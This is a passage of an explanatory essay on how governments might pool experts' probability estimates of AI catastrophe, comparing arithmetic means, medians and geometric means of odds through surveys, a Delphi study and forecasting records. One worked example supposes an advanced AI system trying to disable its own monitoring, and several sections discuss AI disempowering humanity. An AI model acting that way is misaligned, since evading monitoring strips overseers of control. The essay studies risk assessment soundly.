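Among the three groups with both figures, the two rules give different answers only for the 2023 researchers, and only at a threshold of 10%. For the later researchers, the results would differ at thresholds above 10% and up to 18.3%, and for the safety leaders, at thresholds above 25% and up to 34%. A government with a threshold of 1% or 2% would get the same answer from either rule for any of these three groups. Its choice of whom to ask would matter more, because the safety leaders' median is about 66 times the superforecasters'. Some of that difference arises because the two groups were estimating the probability of different events.

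### What happens when the answers cluster

Pooling rules can give different results only if the estimates differ. In November 2026, for example, Kauk put the researchers' question, word for word, to 241 large language models from 33 developers, ran every query five times, and got mostly similar answers. The models' median estimate was 10.0% and their mean was 10.2%. The middle 90% of their estimates lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, and the standard deviation was 4.6 percentage points, compared with 23.0 for the researchers surveyed in 2023.

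Using the median instead of the mean would change the decision only if the threshold fell between 10.0% and 10.2%. The geometric mean of odds would also be close. Even for two advisers at the ends of the models' range, 3.5% and 15.8%, the arithmetic mean is 9.7% and the geometric mean of odds is 7.6%. For the earlier pair, who said 0.1% and 10%, the results of these two rules differed by a factor of nearly five.

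This agreement shouldn't reassure a government much. Kauk warns that the answers are not independent judgments and probably reflect the models' training data, which may include published polls of experts. In 18% of the explanations, the models mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Counting 241 such answers could mean counting the same few human sources many times. The choice of models also matters at a threshold of 10%, because the estimate for a typical model rose from 7.0% among the cheapest models to 13.2% among the most expensive. Kauk treats price as a rough proxy for capability.

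### Two analyses in which the rule drove the headline

In 2022 the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund attached to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered prizes for arguments that would change its estimates of AI risk. One entry, *"Dissolving" AI Risk*, by an analyst writing as Froolow, gave a headline figure of 1.6% for the risk of catastrophe from an out-of-control AI. That figure is a geometric mean of odds. The arithmetic mean of the same results is 9.65%, about six times as high.

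Froolow began with a chain of steps that must all happen for AI to cause a catastrophe. One step is that AI with the right goals proves much harder to build than AI with the wrong ones, given that people have strong incentives to build AI at all. Survey respondents had estimated the probability of each step, assuming that the earlier ones had happened. Many times over, the simulation drew one value for each step from the spread of answers and multiplied the values together to get a synthetic forecast. Of the resulting forecasts, 33.2% were below 1% and 7.6% were above 35%.

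Because those results are so lopsided, the two means are far apart. At a threshold of 2% or 5%, the arithmetic mean would justify a measure, but the geometric mean of odds would not. The choice of mean also determined whether the essay disagreed with its sponsor, the Future Fund, whose own estimates implied a risk of roughly 9% before 2100. Froolow's simulation roughly matched that figure on the arithmetic mean, but on the geometric mean of odds it suggested that the fund had greatly overestimated the risk. Froolow later described the preference for the geometric mean of odds as weak, and considered the full distribution more important than either mean.

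A separate objection is that the simulation treated the steps as independent, so one synthetic forecast could combine an optimist's answer to the first step with a pessimist's answer to the second. Real people are usually more consistent. Suppose one respondent gives 90% for each of two steps and another gives 10% for each. Multiplying each respondent's answers gives totals of 81% and 1%, with an arithmetic mean of 41%. Mixing their answers at random gives four equally likely forecasts, 81%, 9%, 9% and 1%, with a mean of 25%. The geometric mean of odds also falls, from 17% to 12.5%.

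Critics therefore suggested multiplying each respondent's answers together before pooling the results. If people who are pessimistic about one step tend to be pessimistic about the others, this would probably have raised both of Froolow's figures. In the small example it also widens the gap between the two rules, because the arithmetic mean rises by 16 percentage points and the geometric mean of odds by less than 5. Fixing the independence problem would still have left a choice between rules, and that choice may have mattered more.

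The second analysis pools historical frequencies instead of opinions. Forecasters often start from a reference class, a set of past events that resemble the one in question, and ask how often those events went badly. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, by Freitas-Groff, does this for AI that surpasses human abilities in general. One of its reference classes is the arrival of a species much more intelligent than the others, with humanity as the main case. The entries include the share of large animals that died out soon after humans arrived and the effect of invasive mammals on island birds. The share of species driven to extinction has a weighted arithmetic mean of 6.69% and a weighted geometric mean of 0.524%. If those were probabilities of human extinction from AI, the arithmetic mean would meet a 5% threshold, while the geometric mean would not meet a 1% threshold.

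For the same reference class, Freitas-Groff also estimates the share of available resources that the newly intelligent species ends up controlling. The weighted arithmetic mean is 5.99%, more than 400 times the weighted geometric mean of 0.0141%. Both means measure how much the species controls, not how likely a catastrophe is. A species could be certain to control 6% of resources, so comparing either mean with a threshold for action would be an error.

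The gap is so large at least partly because the smallest entry in that row is less than one part in ten billion. If nine of ten equally weighted entries are 10% and the tenth is as small as Freitas-Groff's smallest, the arithmetic mean is 9% and the geometric mean is about 1.2%. Without the tenth entry, both means would be 10%. So the geometric mean depends heavily on whether the analyst thinks that one remote comparison belongs in the class.

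These figures also call for caution because at least three rows of Freitas-Groff's summary give a geometric mean higher than the arithmetic mean, which is impossible if both use the same entries and weights. For the likelihood that a current AI system kills eight billion people, the geometric mean is 0.139%, higher than even the largest entry, 0.104%. Freitas-Groff calls the exercise rough and non-academic. Its overall range for extinction caused by such AI by 2070 is 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, and the averages range from about 0.03% to 4%, depending on how one combines and interprets the classes. A 1% threshold falls inside both ranges.

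### A panel of experts and a 10% reference level

Only one of the large expert studies, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), compares its estimates with a tolerable level of risk. It used the Delphi method, in which panellists answer the same questions over several rounds and see each other's answers and reasons between rounds. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk. For each risk in their own field, they spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the following five years. Catastrophic meant more than one million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or an intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide.

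Saeri and colleagues pooled the answers with the arithmetic mean. Assuming organisations and governments carry on as they are, the mean probability of a catastrophic outcome was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. Among the five risks the panel judged most severe, it was highest for AI systems with dangerous capabilities (21.5%) and for weapons and cyberattacks (21.0%). With pragmatic, cost-effective precautions, the mean was still above 10% for five risks and above 5% for all 24.

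One advantage of the mean for this kind of question is that the five average scores for a risk always add up to 100, which five medians might not. But Saeri and colleagues report that the panel disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe, so the medians would probably be lower than the means, and some of the 18 risks might then drop below 10%. Even using means, a few might drop below 10% with a different sample of experts. For false or misleading information, for example, the mean was 12.8%, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.9% to 18.1%.

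Saeri and colleagues chose the 10% level themselves. In a footnote, they call it "a descriptive reference level" for comparing the risks, not an objective threshold. They add that small changes in the definitions of harm could move individual risks across it. In their discussion, however, they say that a 10% probability of catastrophe over five years would count as "intolerable" under many risk-governance frameworks. They support this by citing other work on risk governance, not by calculating costs and benefits, and they acknowledge that they didn't study how well any precaution would work.

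The two descriptions are compatible, because a 10% risk can be intolerable even if the limit of tolerable risk is lower. Under British nuclear rules, a yearly risk of death of 1 in 10,000 is already too high for an individual member of the public. If the right limit for AI were 1%, the mean estimates for all 24 risks would exceed it, and the median estimates for most of them might well exceed it too. The pooling rule is likely to matter more at 10%, the level that Saeri and colleagues picked for convenience, than at the much stricter limits that regulators often use. The 18 risks don't show that a catastrophe of some kind is almost certain, because the panel didn't estimate that combined probability and the risks overlap.

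### Why different events must not go into one pool

Pooling assumes that the estimates are for the same event, but most of the figures above are for different events. Suppose a government pooled four of them: the researchers' latest median of 10% for extinction or disempowerment at any time, the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction by 2100, the 2026 panel's 2% for the death of a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress is slow, and the Delphi study's 21.5% for a million deaths or a $100 billion loss from dangerous capabilities by 2030. The arithmetic mean is 8.5% and the geometric mean of odds is 3.8%. The choice between them would decide whether a 5% threshold is met, even though neither is the probability of any particular event.

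Even within one panel, estimates vary widely with the event being forecast. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute also asked its experts about an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, and their median was 62%. For the death of more than a tenth of humanity by 2050, the same panel's median was 1% if progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. One person can hold all of these views without contradiction, so averaging them would mistake a difference between questions for a difference of opinion. Saeri and colleagues make a similar point when comparing their Delphi panel with forecasting tournaments. The tournaments put the risk by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, far below the panel's figures, but one of their definitions of a catastrophe required 800 million deaths, while the panel's required one million.

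Even the worst outcomes are distinct events. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses "extinction" only for a world with no living humans. A disaster that killed billions would not count as extinction if anyone survived, and an AI that could wreck the world's institutions would still need a way to kill the survivors. Disempowerment is a separate outcome, because AI systems could take permanent control without killing many people. One of the safety leaders surveyed in February 2026 put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they said might not make the future bad.

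When one event includes another, estimates of the two can still be checked for consistency. A person's probability of "extinction or disempowerment by 2100" must be at least as high as their probability of extinction by 2100. No such rule connects disempowerment with mass death, because either can happen without the other. The rule is also useful only for finding inconsistencies. Converting an estimate of the wider event into one of the narrower event would require knowing how often disempowerment ends in extinction.

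The threshold must also be calculated for the same event that the estimates describe. In the formula p ≥ C / (rL), L is the loss from that event, so if the loss is a tenth as large, the threshold is ten times as high. A government that compared its threshold for human extinction with the Delphi panel's 21.5% would act much too readily, because a financial loss of $100 billion is enough to count as a catastrophe in that study.

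Differences in dates cause similar trouble. The researchers' general question has no date, so a respondent might have been thinking of this century or the next ten thousand years. A dated estimate can be converted to another horizon by assuming a constant yearly risk, but that assumption often fails. On the 2026 panel, the median expert put the chance of a tenth of humanity dying by 2030 at 1% if progress is rapid. At a constant rate, this would grow to about 15% by 2100, which is higher than the panel's actual median of 10%. For slow progress, the same conversion takes 0.08% by 2030 to about 1.3% by 2100, which is lower than the actual median of 2%.

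Public statements by individuals are even harder to compare. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* reports that Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on aligning AI with human values, has put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%. The article's summary instead gives the period as "this decade", which would end several years sooner. The International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of deep learning, agreed in a BBC interview that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate". He also said that nobody knows how to estimate it. If the yearly risk stayed constant, 10% over ten years would mean about 54% by 2100, though neither man made that calculation.

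Hubinger gave a lower limit, and Hinton called someone else's number reasonable. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives no percentage. He claims that everyone will die if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, which is a probability close to 100%, but conditional on somebody building it. Including any of these three statements in an average requires an extra assumption about how the person who made it would answer the government's question.

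People who think the risk is low often give no number. The L.A. Times describes optimists who expect testing and human control of the physical world to keep AI in check, but quotes no probability from them. The lowest figures come from anonymous respondents, such as the AI researchers who answered 0% and the seven participants in the 2022 tournament who put the risk of extinction from AI at exactly zero. A panel built from public statements would therefore tend to leave out the lowest estimates. On the seven-adviser panel, removing only the 0.01% estimate raised the geometric mean of odds above a 2% threshold and the median above 5%.

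## Should one average the probabilities or the odds?

The arithmetic mean of the seven advisers' estimates is 14.1% and the geometric mean of odds is 1.8%, so a government with a threshold between those figures has to decide which average to use. The choice depends largely on why the advisers disagree. If they are relying on rival models of how AI will develop, only one of which is right, a short proof favours averaging the probabilities. But if each has seen a different part of the evidence, averaging the odds can come closer to what they would conclude by sharing everything they know.

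### If only one adviser is right

Suppose the government believes that exactly one of the seven estimates takes proper account of all the available evidence, and that the other six add nothing useful. It can't tell which one to trust, so it gives each adviser a 1/7 chance of being right. By the law of total probability, the government's own probability should then be

P(catastrophe) = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ,

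where wᵢ is the chance that adviser i is right. With equal weights this is the arithmetic mean, 14.1%. The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds*, by Mennen, gives this as one of its main arguments. The weights have to be the government's views after it has seen the estimates. If an answer of 60% makes the government doubt that adviser's judgment, the adviser's weight should drop below 1/7. The proof also assumes that somebody on the panel is right.

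The arithmetic mean also suits expected-cost calculations, because an expected loss of pL is proportional to p. Suppose someone can choose between a sure gain of 10 and a gamble that pays 500 with probability p and otherwise nothing. The gamble has the higher expected value if p is above 10/500, or 2%, which is also the threshold in the case of the two advisers. Two experts estimate p at 10% and 0.1%, which would make the gamble worth 50 and 0.5 respectively. If each has an even chance of being right, the gamble is worth 25.25, the same value the arithmetic mean of 5.05% gives. The geometric mean of odds gives a probability of 1.04% and a value of only 5.2, so anyone using it would take the sure 10.

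The gap grows much larger if the pessimist answers one in a billion and the prize rises to 500,000. The gamble is worth 50,000 on the optimist's estimate, so even a 50% chance that the optimist is right makes it worth 25,000. The geometric mean of odds falls to about one in 95,000, which makes the gamble worth only 5.3, so the sure 10 still looks better.

A defender of the geometric mean can reply that careful forecasters would rarely disagree this much. Someone who says one in a billion about an event that a competent colleague puts at 10% has presumably seen decisive evidence, and in that case the chooser should follow the extreme estimate. But experts also arrive at tiny probabilities by reporting a model's output without allowing for the chance that the model is wrong. Nobody has decisive evidence about AI catastrophe, so the government has good reason to suspect that an estimate like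 one in a billion was produced this way.

The total-probability argument implies that the government must average the quantity its decision depends on, which may not be the quantity the experts estimated. Suppose two experts put the yearly chance that an institution fails at 10% and 0.1%, and the institution's value is proportional to how long it lasts. The experts then expect it to last 10 years and 1,000 years, an average of 505 years. Taking the arithmetic mean of their probabilities instead gives a yearly risk of 5.05%, which implies an expected lifetime of only about 20 years.

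Yearly estimates of AI risk cause a milder version of this problem. Yearly risks of 1% and 0.01% grow to about 53% and 0.75% over 75 years, and those totals average 26.8%. Averaging the yearly risks first gives 0.505% a year, or 31.6% over the period. If one adviser is right about the yearly risk and the threshold applies to the total, the correct figure is 26.8%. The order also matters for the geometric mean of odds, which gives 8.4% if the government pools the totals and 7.3% if it pools the yearly risks.

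### If each adviser holds part of the evidence

Advocates of the geometric mean of odds have in mind a different kind of disagreement, in which one person knows much more than the other. Suppose an outsider who knows little about an event puts its probability at 10%, while an insider with privileged information puts it at 0.1%. If the insider had ten times as much evidence and said 0.01% instead, the combined estimate should fall noticeably. The geometric mean of odds would fall from 1.04% to 0.33%, but the arithmetic mean would barely move, from 5.05% to 5.0%.

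One reply is that the insider should have more weight than the outsider under either rule. This lowers the arithmetic mean but barely makes it more sensitive to the insider's answer. With nine-tenths of the weight on the insider, the mean is 1.09% if the insider says 0.1% and 1.01% if the insider says 0.01%. It can't go below 1%, because the weights still give the outsider a one-in-ten chance of being right. If the outsider does have that chance, this lower limit is correct. The example is persuasive mainly because the insider knows more by stipulation, and a government choosing between two AI experts has no such assurance about either of them.

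Pettigrew and Weisberg give a cleaner case in *Geometric Pooling*. Two people start with the same probabilities for two tosses of a coin: 1/3 for two heads, 1/3 for two tails, and 1/6 for each mixed sequence. One then sees that the first toss is heads and the other sees that the second is tails, so between them they know that the sequence is heads, then tails. A geometric pool of their updated probabilities gives that sequence 100%, while the arithmetic mean gives it only 1/3. The arithmetic mean also leaves a 1/3 chance of two heads, although one of them saw a tail. Under geometric pooling, a single zero rules out an outcome, which is an advantage here because each zero comes from an observation.

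Geometric pooling does less well when the two people pool their opinions about how biased the coin is. Suppose one has seen 70 heads in 100 tosses and the other 30 heads in a separate 100. Together they have seen 100 heads in 200 tosses. Pettigrew and Weisberg prove that geometric pooling gives them the opinion a single person would hold after seeing 50 heads in 100 tosses. This favours the correct bias but uses only half the evidence, and with fifty people it would use only a fiftieth. They call the record of geometric pooling "a mixed bag". The arithmetic mean does worse, leaving two peaks near 30% and 70%, neither of which fits the combined record. But if the question is only whether the next toss will be heads, the arithmetic mean of the two people's probabilities is close to correct, provided that their samples are large and of equal size.

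Sample size can matter more than the choice of mean. The advisers who say 10% and 0.1% might have got those numbers by counting disasters in comparable cases. If each had studied 1,000 cases, they would have found 100 disasters and 1 disaster, and the combined rate would be 101 in 2,000, or 5.05%, which is the arithmetic mean. If the adviser who says 10% had instead found 10 disasters in 100 cases, the combined rate would be 11 in 1,100, or 1%, which is close to the geometric mean of odds.

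When people have independent evidence, neither mean combines it properly. Mennen gives the example of two experts who start at 50%, collect independent evidence, and both end at 25%. Each has found evidence that favours "no" by three to one. Together that is nine to one, so the right conclusion is 10%, even though both experts say 25%. If they had started at 10% and both risen to 25%, the right conclusion would be 50%. For two people with a shared starting point, the rule is

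combined odds = (o₁ × o₂) / starting odds.

Applied to the advisers at 10% and 0.1%, this formula gives very different answers for different starting points:

| Shared starting probability | What the advisers have learned | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Only the worried adviser has found evidence | 10% |
| 1% | Both have, in opposite directions | 1.1% |
| 10% | Only the unworried adviser has found evidence | 0.1% |

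The geometric mean of odds is nearly right if the advisers started at around 1%, but badly wrong if they started at either of the other two points. People disagree about the right starting point for AI catastrophe. Someone who compares the risk with past predictions of the end of the world will start very low, while someone who compares it with the arrival of a more intelligent species may start above 10%.

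An estimate near zero need not come from strong evidence. Mennen gives the example of two experts predicting the next twenty flips of a coin. One gives every possible sequence about a one-in-a-million chance, while the other gives one particular sequence a 10% chance. The second expert is claiming remarkable knowledge, whereas the first is only giving the default estimate. An estimate of 0.01% for AI catastrophe could likewise be a default or a finding, depending on who gives it and why.

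The assumption holds in some cases. A commenter on Mennen's essay simulated experts who all start from a probability of 50%, follow the same stream of news about an event, and stop reading at random times. Those who read for longer tended to reach more extreme probabilities, and averaging the log-odds beat averaging the probabilities across a wide range of settings. Mennen agreed that this was a good model of a case where averaging the log-odds does better. But the result depends on everyone starting at 50%. If the experts had started at one in ten thousand, the better-informed ones would often be those whose probabilities had risen furthest from zero.

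Two further examples from the same discussion show that one can't choose between the averages from the estimates alone. In the first, nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million and a tenth person says one in ten. The arithmetic mean is 1%, which makes a cheap ticket look like an excellent investment. In the second, ten people estimate the chance of catching, within a year, a virus whose genome contains a given sequence. Nine look at the length of the sequence and say one in 100 million. The tenth checks a database, finds the sequence in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19, and says one in ten. The ten estimates are the same in both examples, but in the second the lone dissenter is right. The geometric mean of odds is about one in 20 million in each case, which is a tolerable estimate for the lottery but absurdly low for the virus.

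### When new evidence arrives

When new evidence arrives, the advisers could revise their own estimates and let the government pool them again, or the government could revise the pooled estimate directly. If everyone agrees how strong the evidence is, it seems that both procedures should give the same answer. Statisticians call this property external Bayesianity, a term that goes back to Albert Madansky in 1964. Christian Genest proved in 1984 that, under fairly general conditions, only geometric pooling has it.

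Let the two advisers at 10% and 0.1% learn that an advanced AI system has tried to disable its own monitoring. Both agree that such an incident had a 50% chance of happening if a catastrophe is coming and a 5% chance if it isn't, so each adviser's odds go up tenfold, to probabilities of 52.6% and 0.99%. The results of the two procedures are:

| Order | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
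| Pool first, then update | 34.7% | 9.5% |
| Update first, then pool | 26.8% | 9.5% |

The geometric mean of odds is the same whether one averages the estimates before or after updating on the incident, because the incident adds the same amount to each adviser's log-odds, and therefore to the average. With the arithmetic mean, the order would determine whether a government with a 30% threshold acted.

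This inconsistency can cost money. In *Groupthink*, Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak (2014) imagine a company board assessing two proposed factories, one for anvils and one for balloons. Half the members give anvils a 2/3 chance of success and balloons 1/3, and the other half reverse the figures. All treat the outcomes as independent. A broker offers a bet that costs $20,000 and pays $37,000 if exactly one factory succeeds. Every member puts the chance of that at 5/9, so the expected payment is about $20,560 and the board accepts. The anvil factory then fails, and the broker offers a second bet, which costs $18,000 and pays $37,000 if the balloon factory fails too. The board's average probability for that is 1/2, so the expected payment is $18,500 and it accepts again. The board has spent $38,000 and will receive $37,000 whether or not the balloon factory succeeds. If the anvil factory had succeeded,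 the broker could have offered the second bet on the balloon factory succeeding, with the same result.

Supporters of the arithmetic mean can answer that the board should not have kept the weights equal after the anvils failed. The members who were optimistic about anvils had given that failure a 1/3 chance and the others had given it 2/3, so the others now deserve twice the weight. With those weights, the probability that the balloons fail is 4/9, the second bet is worth about $16,440, and the board turns it down. The same correction works for the two AI advisers. Before the incident, the worried adviser gave it a 9.5% chance and the other gave it about 5.0%. Weighting them in that proportion, about 65% to 35%, raises the mean of their updated estimates from 26.8% to 34.7%, which matches the result of pooling first.

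The arithmetic mean therefore handles new evidence correctly if the government also changes how much weight it gives each adviser, whereas the geometric mean of odds does so only if the weights stay fixed. With the same change in weights, the geometric mean would give 17.8% after the incident instead of 9.5%. Anyone who thinks advisers should gain influence when events go as they predicted therefore has little reason to want external Bayesianity. But a government rarely adjusts the weights on a panel this way, and it may have promised every member equal weight. External Bayesianity also applies only to evidence whose strength everyone accepts, and an adviser who thinks the risk is negligible may well regard an incident like this one as a software fault unrelated to catastrophe.

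Geometric pooling would protect the board from the broker, but it would also make the board reject the first bet, which every member thinks is worth taking. If the board pools its probabilities for the four possible combinations of success and failure, each combination comes out at 25%. The chance that exactly one factory succeeds is then 50%, so the board values the bet at $18,500 and turns it down. Russell and colleagues prove that no rule can treat all members alike, treat all outcomes alike, agree with the members whenever they are unanimous, and give the same result whether the group updates before or after pooling.

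### Merging and dividing outcomes

The advisers on the two factories agreed on 5/9, and geometric pooling gave 1/2 because the board pooled a more detailed set of outcomes. The same thing can happen with AI. Suppose the government counts both extinction and permanent disempowerment as a catastrophe, and two advisers agree that the total risk is 10%:

| | Extinction | Disempowerment without extinction | Neither |
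|---|---|---|---|
| First adviser | 9% | 1% | 90% |
| Second adviser | 1% | 9% | 90% |
| Arithmetic mean | 5% | 5% | 90% |
| Geometric pool | 3.1% | 3.1% | 93.8% |

As with two outcomes, the geometric means have been scaled to add up to 100%. The two kinds of catastrophe come to 6.25% in total. If the government had merged them before pooling, both estimates would have been 10%, and so would the pooled estimate. With a threshold of 8%, the government should therefore act if it pools estimates of catastrophe as a whole, but not if it pools estimates of the two kinds separately.

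Splitting up the good outcomes moves the figure the other way. Suppose the same two advisers agree on a 10% risk of catastrophe, but one gives an 80% chance that transformative AI arrives safely and a 10% chance that it never arrives, while the other reverses those two numbers. Geometric pooling over the three outcomes then puts the risk of catastrophe at 15%. In general, splitting an outcome into parts that the advisers disagree about lowers its share of the pool. An official who wanted a particular answer could therefore get it by choosing how to divide the outcomes, without changing any adviser's estimate of the risk.

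Mennen rejects the geometric mean of odds because the pooled probabilities of all possible outcomes may not add up to 100%. For example, three experts might consider three outcomes, exactly one of which must happen, with each expert giving a different outcome 50% and the other two 25%. The geometric mean of odds gives every outcome 32.5%, for a total of about 97%. Scaling each figure up to one third fixes the total, but Mennen objects that the probability of the first outcome then rises only because somebody asked the experts about the other two. The arithmetic mean avoids this problem because it gives the same result whether one pools before or after adding outcomes together, a property called marginalization.

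*A Bayesian Aggregation Paradox* defends the geometric mean by arguing that the trouble comes from merging outcomes, and that it also affects ordinary reasoning about evidence. A comment on it gives the example of a coin that may be fair, always land heads or always land tails. Two people each give a 50% chance that the coin is fair, but one thinks it otherwise always lands heads and the other thinks it otherwise always lands tails. If they see it land heads, the first should become less confident that it is fair, while the second should become certain that it is. How strongly a head supports "fair" over "not fair" therefore depends on what "not fair" includes.

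Mennen replied that the experts in the three-outcome example disagree about what would happen if the first outcome doesn't, and that pooling all three outcomes takes account of this disagreement, which pooling only two leaves out. This explains why geometric pooling gives different results for different divisions, but it doesn't tell a government which division to use. If everybody agrees on the probability of a catastrophe, it is hard to see why a disagreement about what happens otherwise should change that probability.

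A government could limit the damage by always pooling estimates for the yes-or-no question of whether a catastrophe happens, and by defining catastrophe before anyone gives an estimate. It might also want the pooled probability of an event to depend only on the members' probabilities for that event, and updating before pooling to give the same result as updating after. But Russell and colleagues also show that, with three or more outcomes, no rule can meet both conditions unless it lets one member decide everything. The arithmetic mean meets the first condition and geometric pooling meets the second.

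### One alarmist, or many zeros

The most common complaint against the arithmetic mean is that one alarmed adviser can keep it high, as the answer of 60% does on the panel of seven. On the total-probability argument, the high mean is correct if that adviser has a one-in-seven chance of being right. A critic must argue that the chance is smaller and that the adviser should therefore get less weight, and could reasonably do so if the adviser has a poor record or can't explain the number. But a government that gives everyone equal weight for fairness, without considering who is likely to be right, can't use the total-probability argument to defend the result.

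The geometric mean of odds also has a fault, since it cannot handle answers of zero, which are common. In AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), researchers assumed that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and divided 100 percentage points among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst category was 5% and the mean was 14%. Of those who answered, 48% gave it at least 10%, and 25% gave it zero.

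Someone who wants a geometric mean of odds from such a survey must either drop that quarter or replace each zero with a small number, or floor. Lowering the floor from 0.1% to 0.0001% divides those respondents' odds by about 1,000. Because they make up a quarter of the sample, it divides the pooled odds by the fourth root of 1,000, or about 5.6. To see what that can do to a decision, suppose the other three-quarters had a geometric mean of odds of 8% (a figure invented for this example):

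| Treatment of the zeros | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|
| Drop them | 8% |
| Replace with 0.1% | 2.8% |
| Replace with 0.0001% | 0.5% |

The survey doesn't show which of the two floors is right, because a respondent who entered zero in one of five boxes that had to add up to 100 could have meant anything from "less than half a percent" to "impossible". Switching from the higher floor to the lower one would reduce the arithmetic mean by about a fortieth of a percentage point.

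Some advocates of the geometric mean would drop the zeros, arguing that anyone who gives a possible event zero probability hasn't taken the question seriously. That may be fair for one careless answer on a small panel, but dropping a quarter of a survey, all of it from the unworried end, would bias the result upwards. Another common remedy is to clip extreme answers, for example by raising everything below the 5th percentile to the 5th percentile. This doesn't help when a quarter of the answers are zero, because the 5th percentile is then zero too. So for surveys with many zeros, the geometric mean of odds depends mostly on how the analyst chooses to treat them. A panel's organisers can avoid this by asking for odds such as "1 in 5,000" instead of percentages, and by asking anyone who answers zero for the smallest number they would defend.

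### Rival models or partial evidence?

Advocates of the geometric mean of odds have narrowed their advice in response to these arguments. They still recommend it as the default for all-things-considered judgments, meaning estimates from people who have already allowed for other views and for their own mistakes. For models with mutually exclusive assumptions, they recommend the arithmetic mean, with each estimate weighted by the probability of its assumption, as the law of total probability requires. For example, an analyst might estimate when transformative AI will arrive if it comes from today's methods, and again if it comes from computer emulation of human brains. If some estimates are badly calibrated outliers, advocates suggest removing them and taking the geometric mean of the remaining odds. If nobody can identify them reliably, they suggest the median or another rule that resists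 outliers.

This advice is sensible, but estimates of AI catastrophe don't fall clearly into either of the main categories. In several ways they resemble the output of rival models. Most of the evidence is public, and the advisers have read many of the same papers and argued with each other for years. If they differed mainly because they had seen different facts, sharing those facts should bring them closer together. But the experts in the Delphi study described earlier shared their reasons and still disagreed sharply. The remaining disagreements are often about large assumptions, such as whether people would keep control of a system far more capable than themselves. Estimates as far apart as 0.01% and 60% are also hard to explain as slightly different readings of the same evidence.

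However, few advisers rely on a single model. Someone who says 10% has usually already allowed for the possibility that the danger is imaginary, so it would be odd for the government to treat "10%" as a theory with a certain chance of being true. Suppose both advisers agree that the risk is 50% if AI systems turn out to be hard to control and negligible if they are easy to control. The one who says 10% thinks there is a 20% chance that they will be hard to control, and the one who says 0.1% thinks there is a 0.2% chance. They agree on both models and disagree about how likely each is, so the government still has to decide how to pool 20% and 0.2%. Advisers also have some evidence that others lack. An AI company employee may know the results of unpublished tests, and a biological weapons specialist may know how difficult a particular attack would be. Differences that come from such knowledge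 fit the partial-evidence reading much better.

A panel may contain both kinds of disagreement, and a government could then use both the geometric and the arithmetic mean. Suppose the three lowest of the seven advisers think that AI will stay under control and the four highest think that it may not. Advisers within each camp differ in judgment and evidence, so the government takes the geometric mean of their odds, which gives 0.07% for the low camp and 16.9% for the high one. The two camps hold rival models, so it then takes the arithmetic mean of these results, weighted by the number of advisers in each camp. The pooled estimate is 9.7%, or 11.9% if the adviser who says 3% belongs with the low camp instead. Either estimate meets a threshold of 5%, but whether the estimate meets a threshold of 10% depends on which camp that adviser belongs to.

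Even on assumptions that favour averaging the log-odds, 1.8% may be too low an estimate to base the decision on. Suppose the evidence supports one correct probability, and each adviser reports it with an independent random error that is equally likely to raise or lower the log-odds by a given amount. The average of the log-odds is then a good but uncertain estimate of the correct log-odds. The seven answers are spread so widely that the correct odds could easily be 3.6 times higher or lower than the pooled odds, which corresponds to probabilities of about 6.2% and 0.5%. These are roughly equally plausible, and their average is 3.4%. Averaging over the whole range of plausible values, with bell-shaped errors and no other information, gives about 3.6%. A government with a 2% threshold should then act, even though the geometric mean of odds gives only 1.8%.

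## Which rule has forecast best, and does that record apply to catastrophe?

In most tests on questions with known answers, the geometric mean of odds has forecast slightly better than the median and the arithmetic mean. But little of this evidence comes from events with probabilities below 1%, the range where the seven advisers disagree most and where many thresholds for AI catastrophe lie.

### Scoring forecasts of a rare event

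The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome. The other common measure, the log score, is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecast of p therefore scores −ln(p) if the event happens and −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't. For both measures, lower is better.

Suppose there are 1,000 separate risks and 10 of them come true. Four forecasters each give the same number for every risk, and their average scores are:

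| Forecast for every risk | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.00990 | 0.056 |
| 0.1% | 0.00998 | 0.070 |
| One in a million | 0.01000 | 0.138 |
| 5% | 0.01150 | 0.081 |

Both scores rank the correct forecast of 1% first. The Brier score ranks one in a million above 5%, although one in a million is too low by a factor of 10,000 and 5% is too high by a factor of only five. The log score ranks 5% higher. A forecast of zero would get a Brier score of 0.01000, almost as good as the best, and an infinitely bad log score. A pooling rule that gives far too little probability to rare events can therefore do well on the Brier score, which many of the comparisons use.

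### How the averages have scored

*Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) compared ways of combining forecasts by more than 1,300 experts on 69 geopolitical events. The geometric mean of odds had a better Brier score than the median or the arithmetic mean. An adjusted version, which multiplied the average log-odds by a constant to make the forecasts more extreme, did better still. The essay *Aggregating forecasts* points out that the real forecasts didn't fit the statistical assumptions behind this formula, and that the constant came from the same data.

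A larger comparison used Metaculus, a website where people forecast public questions. One user pooled the forecasts on 847 yes-or-no questions after the answers were known. Half of the questions had at least 78 forecasters. The log scores were:

| Rule | Recent forecasts weighted more heavily | All forecasts weighted equally |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.370 | 0.409 |
| Median | 0.380 | 0.417 |
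| Arithmetic mean | 0.392 | 0.438 |

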